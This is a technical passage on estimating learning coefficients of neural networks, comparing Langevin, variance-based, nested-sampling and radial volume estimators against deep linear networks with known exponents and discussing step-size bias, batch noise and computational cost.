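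Estimating λ from a Wang–Landau walk over continuous weights would require log V or log g at several excess-loss thresholds, along with the measure and the region the walk could visit. It would not require the normalizing constant of g or an absolute volume. When λ is large, the walk would not need to reach the minimum, because nearly all the volume lies just below the threshold and the slope of log g against log excess loss is λ − 1. Independent runs would show how much of the estimated slope is noise.

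The walk would still be slow in high dimensions. In a bowl, a move with a fair chance of acceptance changes log ε by only about 1/d, so crossing a tenfold range of losses takes on the order of d² moves. Each move requires evaluating the loss, which takes compute that also grows with d, so the total compute grows as d³, as it does for nested sampling.

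## Tests against known exponents and Langevin estimates

The Langevin estimate takes far less computation than any volume method that finds λ, so whether to replace it depends on how inaccurate it is. Researchers can measure its error on a few networks whose exponents are known exactly.

### From the volume law to the Langevin formula

The Langevin formula follows from the same gamma distribution as Handley and Lemos's dimension. Let β be the inverse temperature per data point, so that nβ is the τ of earlier sections. For a pure power law, the excess loss along a perfect Langevin chain then has a density proportional to

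ε^(λ−1) · e^(−nβε)

Its mean is

∫ ε^λ e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ)

Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. With β = 1/log n, the multiplier is n/log n, as in the first section. If the multiplicity m is above one, the product is roughly λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ), so estimating λ by tempered sampling has the same logarithmic bias as estimating it from the slope of measured volumes.

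Uniform sampling below a ceiling replaces the factor e^(−nβε) with a sharp cut-off. Drawing a random ceiling c with density proportional to V(c)·e^(−nβc), then a uniform point below it, gives exactly the distribution of the Langevin chain. For a power law, the ceilings average (λ + 1)/(nβ), with a relative spread of 1/√(λ + 1). When λ is a million, the spread is 0.1%, so both methods draw from almost the same thin shell of parameter space. But batch noise is much larger than the tiny loss gaps that the uniform estimate relies on. The noise mostly averages out of the Langevin estimate, because that estimate uses only the shell's average loss.

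The choice of β = 1/log n also limits the error from having only n examples. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (the algebraic name for learning coefficients), restates Watanabe's result that this error is about √β times a random variable with mean zero. The variable's spread approaches a constant as n grows. At β = 1/log n, going from a thousand examples to a million therefore reduces the error by only 29%.

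### Networks with known exponents

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its sets of minima intersect in complicated ways. The smallest example has two layers of width one and a target of zero, which gives the loss (ab)².

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi worked out the global learning coefficient for every deep linear network trained on a linear target with squared error. The general formula involves choosing a subset of the layers. When all M layers have the same width K, it reduces to

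λ = r(2K − r)/2 + [ (M + 1)(K − r)² + j(M − j) ] / (4M)

where r is the rank of the target matrix and j is the remainder from dividing K − r by M. For (ab)² we have M = 2, K = 1, r = 0 and j = 1, which gives λ = 1/2 as before.

Ten layers of width 100 have 100,000 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 50,000. The formula gives λ = 2,750 for a target of rank 0, 4,437.5 for rank 50 and 5,000 for rank 100. Extra layers add weights but don't raise λ, which falls slightly to 4,387.5 for a rank-50 target when there are fifty layers.

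Furman and Lau compared their estimates at randomly generated minima with Aoyagi's global value, which is only a lower bound on the local exponent at those minima. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this mismatch in two ways. For large networks, they constructed the most degenerate minima, where many valleys meet and the local exponent equals Aoyagi's value. For networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, they also generated less degenerate minima and computed the exact local exponent from the ranks of the products of consecutive matrices. This computation requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which become too numerous in larger networks.

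Deep linear networks don't cover every kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the exponents of these networks always equal half the local codimension of the set of minima (the number of constrained directions), which is only an upper bound for other losses. The benchmark includes crossings like (ab)² but nothing like w⁴, whose minimum is a single point of codimension one with an exponent of 1/4 rather than 1/2. A sampler could pass the benchmark and still fail on a network with many quartic directions.

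### How close the estimates come

Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. They tuned the step size once per size class, ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and averaged the loss over the last tenth of each chain. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range and remained accurate when gradient descent had to find the minimum first. The largest class has only 54 results, compared with 93 to 100 in the others, because computation was limited and some chains diverged.

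A separate experiment tested the effect of gradient noise, using a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. One sampler used batches of 32 examples, and the other used the whole dataset at each step and rejected moves with large numerical errors. The two samplers' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, although nobody knows the network's true exponent.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on 100 problems in each class, with a million examples per problem and 50,000 steps per chain. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain Langevin runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which scale each parameter's step using its recent gradients as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They also ranked networks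 by their true exponents more accurately, which is what matters when following one network through training. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

The errors depend on how degenerate the minimum is. In networks with up to 10,000 parameters, plain Langevin sampling was accurate at the less degenerate minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. Two samplers with momentum did best overall at this size. Since trained networks may lie at either kind of minimum, good results at only one kind aren't enough to choose a sampler.

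### Step size and localisation

An estimate that is too low for small step sizes and too high for large ones must be correct at some step size in between. Accuracy at the best step size is therefore weak evidence when the correct value isn't known in advance. The width of the range of step sizes that give accurate estimates is more informative.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives an exact formula for the error in a simple case. (This is Yingjia Cai, not the Cai who worked on proximal nested sampling.) For the loss u², each Langevin step moves u a fraction 2f of the way to zero and then adds noise. Apart from a tiny effect of the pull towards the starting point, the long-run estimate is

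λ̂ = 1/(2(1 − f))

instead of 1/2. At f = 0.05 this is 0.526, and Cai's simulation gave 0.528.

In a network, f is proportional to the curvature along each axis. The steepest axes inflate the estimate most, and the chain diverges if f reaches one on any of them. The flat axes lower the estimate if the chain is too short, as with slice sampling, because the chain needs around 1/(2f) steps to spread out along an axis. If the steepest axis has f = 0.05, an axis with a millionth of its curvature needs about ten million steps. Adaptive step sizes narrow the range of f across axes, which probably explains much of their advantage.

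Crossings can make the chain diverge even where the curvature is zero. On (ab)² with both weights equal to x, the gradient step multiplies x by 1 − gx², where g is proportional to the step size and to nβ. If noise carries the chain to a point where gx² is above 2, the next step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started, and later steps overshoot by more. A deep linear network with M layers has a loss of degree 2M, so its gradients grow faster as M increases. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the standard convergence proofs exclude such losses, and that one theorem shows plain Langevin sampling with a fixed step diverges when gradients grow faster than linearly. In practice the chains often give good estimates before they diverge, and nobody has a theory of why.

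Furman and Lau recommend tracking how often a corrected sampler would accept the proposed steps, and keeping this rate between 0.90 and 0.95. If the rate is too low, the steps should be smaller; their text reverses this. Users can also spot too large a step with the RMSProp version, because it returns estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2 or no number at all. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss.

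Cai's simulations on (ab)² show that tuning to a known exponent can be misleading. At nβ = 10,000, a perfect sampler would return 0.430 rather than the limit of 0.5, because of the logarithm. With f defined as the step size times nβ, the measured averages were 0.398, 0.454 and 0.520 for f = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Someone who adjusted the step size until the estimate equalled 0.5 would therefore choose too large a step, at which the discretisation error cancels the logarithmic bias.

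The estimate also depends on how strongly the chain is pulled towards its starting point. Cai's chain started at (0.2, 0.2), slightly off the minimum. When the pull allowed a typical displacement of 0.05, the estimate was 1.73, more than three times λ. It fell to 0.33 when the allowed displacement was 0.2, and settled near 0.39 when it was 1 or more. The continuous curvature spectrum of Pythia-1B suggests that there may be no such plateau in a neural network.

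### Negative estimates and the variance

The Langevin formula subtracts the loss at the starting point. If that point is not a minimum, the chain moves toward lower loss, and the estimate of λ is negative when the chain's average loss falls below the starting loss. The formula also multiplies any error in the starting loss by nβ. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so an error of 0.001 shifts λ̂ by about 72.

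Imai avoids the starting loss by using the variance, as Handley and Lemos do, but with β = 1/log n:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of the loss along the chain

Imai tested this on the mixture of two bell curves from the first section, with data from a single bell curve, for which λ = 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 50 points, the estimates averaged 0.835. With 1,000 points they averaged 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.139. Half of Handley and Lemos's dimension, which uses β = 1, averaged 0.786 and varied about twice as much between datasets. Imai also cites Watanabe's result that this version generally doesn't converge to λ even with unlimited data, because fluctuations in the sampled loss leave a bias.

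These tests used the full dataset for every loss. On small batches, the differences between batches add to the variance, and multiplying by (nβ)² magnifies them. Cai corrects for this by evaluating each sampled network on several independent batches:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · [ variance of the group averages − (average variance within a group)/(batches per group) ]

In a simulation with nβ = 10,000 and 64 noisy evaluations per point, the noise alone should add 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimates were 6.83 for u² and 6.68 for (ab)². Correcting for the noise reduced them to 0.576 and 0.431, close to the theoretical values for these settings, 0.554 and 0.425. The theoretical value for (ab)² leaves out the step-size error.

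Cai then followed five small networks through training on MNIST. The table gives the average estimates.

| Epoch | Ordinary Langevin estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Correcting for it also reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100, so that the estimate rose instead of falling.

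The noise-corrected estimate still isn't λ. On a perfectly straight slope, which has no minimum, the ordinary estimate is negative and the variance estimate is positive by the same amount. The corrected estimate also depends on how far the chain can move. At epoch 100, increasing the allowed width eightfold raised it from 70 to 894. Cai therefore presents the corrected estimate as a diagnostic at a stated scale.

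### Compression as an indirect check

Exact exponents are not known for large language models, so *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares Langevin estimates with how well the models tolerate compression. A network with a small λ should need less precise weights. For training checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the paper rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and finds the smallest number of values that keeps the increase in loss below 0.5.

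Models with higher estimates needed finer rounding. The relationship was close to linear, with R² of at least 0.98, in fits that excluded some checkpoints. But the estimates and the required precision both mostly rise during training, and plotting the precision against the training step gives similar curves. So the agreement shows that the estimates follow something real about training, but it is weak evidence that they follow λ in particular.

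The estimates are also too small to explain the measured differences in rounding. The paper's theory gives a leading term of (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is one, and the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, so for the largest model this term is less than a millionth of a bit. Like Chen and Murfet's, these estimates come from far outside the near-optimal region, because at nβ = 30 an estimate of 100 means an average excess loss of 3.3 nats. The paper lists sensitivity to temperature and unrealistic values for large networks as problems with the method.

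The paper also added random noise of equal size to every weight and measured how much the model could tolerate. This is nearly the same as the radial measurement, because the noise moves the weights in a random direction. Tolerance to this noise had a more complicated relationship with the Langevin estimates than tolerance to rounding did, perhaps because the weights change in size during training. The trend was clearer when the noise was proportional to each weight, and higher estimates then mostly came with lower tolerance.

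### Three estimators on one loss

The methods can be compared by hand on the loss (ab)². In the box that extends 0.5 in each direction from (1, 0), a point on one arm of the cross, the near-optimal area is exactly 2√ε · ln 3 for ε below 1/16. This is a pure power law with λ = 1/2. In the square around the origin, with a and b each from −1 to 1, λ is also 1/2 but m = 2.

For uniform points below a ceiling ε at the origin, integrating the area formula gives an average log(ε/ℓ) of

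2 + 2/(1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

and λ̂ is one over this. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the average is 2.357 and λ̂ is 0.424. The table gives the results for all three methods without sampling noise. The radial rows use 1,000 evenly spaced directions in each quadrant.

| Method | At (1, 0) | At the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, slope from ε = 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Random directions, slope from ε = 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.02 | 0.50 |
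| Uniform points below ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Tempered sampling at nβ = 10⁴ | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| True λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (1, 0), the radial slope tends to the wrong value, 1, which is d/k with d = 2 and k = 2, as in the earlier argument. The other two methods give the right value. At the origin, the loss grows as the fourth power of distance along almost every ray, so d/k is 1/2 and the radial method gives the correct exponent by coincidence. Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, however, the true area has a slope of only 0.46 because of the thin tails along the arms. The radial method returns 0.50 because its rays miss the ends of those tails.

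A calculation for larger deep linear networks is enough to reveal the coincidence. For the ten-layer network of width 100 with a target of rank 50, the loss is quadratic along almost every ray from a minimum, so the radial slope tends to d/2 = 50,000. This is eleven times the true value at the most degenerate minima.

### A direct test and what it would cost

None of the studies described so far runs nested sampling, or any other direct volume method, on a neural network with a known exponent. Hitchcock and Hoogland benchmark five samplers, all variants of noisy gradient descent, and offer their benchmark for testing others.

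A small first test would show whether uniform sampling works at crossings and how many steps it needs there. Two layers of width 5 have 50 weights, and for a target of rank 2 the formula gives λ = 11.5 at the most degenerate minima, compared with d/2 = 25. Drawing 500 uniform points with 50 slice steps between them takes about 125,000 loss evaluations. Even if the chains had to be a thousand times longer, the arithmetic would take seconds on a GPU.

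Estimation is harder for larger networks. The table compares the methods for a network with a million parameters, using the same GPU, number of examples and slice steps per point as in the earlier cost estimates. The radial estimate is assumed to use 500 directions, and the Langevin estimate 50,000 steps with batches of 500.

| Method | Gradients? | Small changing batches? | What it returns | Time at d = 10⁶ | Growth with d |
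|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | No | No | A likely lower bound on the star-shaped volume; not λ | 20 seconds | d |
| Uniform points below one ceiling | Optional | No | λ | Two months | d² |
| Nested sampling, tenfold drop in loss | Optional | No | Volume ratios and λ | Over 300,000 years | d³ |
| Wang–Landau walk, tenfold range | Optional | No | Density up to a constant, and λ | Impractical | d³ |
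| Langevin average | Yes | Yes | λ | 15 seconds | d |
| Noise-corrected variance | Yes | Yes | λ, without a starting loss | 50 seconds | d |

The Langevin times are based on the assumption that 50,000 steps are enough at every size. Hitchcock and Hoogland used that many at 100 million parameters, which would take about 25 minutes on this GPU. The benchmark supports the assumption for deep linear networks, but the number of steps needed for networks with nonlinearities is unknown. Real language models also take more computation per example. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about three and a half hours on a newer GPU, with chains of only 100 steps.

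Langevin chains run at many temperatures can also measure volume. The average excess loss at inverse temperature τ is the rate at which log Z(τ) falls, so integrating this average from τ = 0 gives the total fall in log Z. But the chains at low τ have to explore the whole prior, and they can miss a narrow basin at an abrupt transition, as annealing can.
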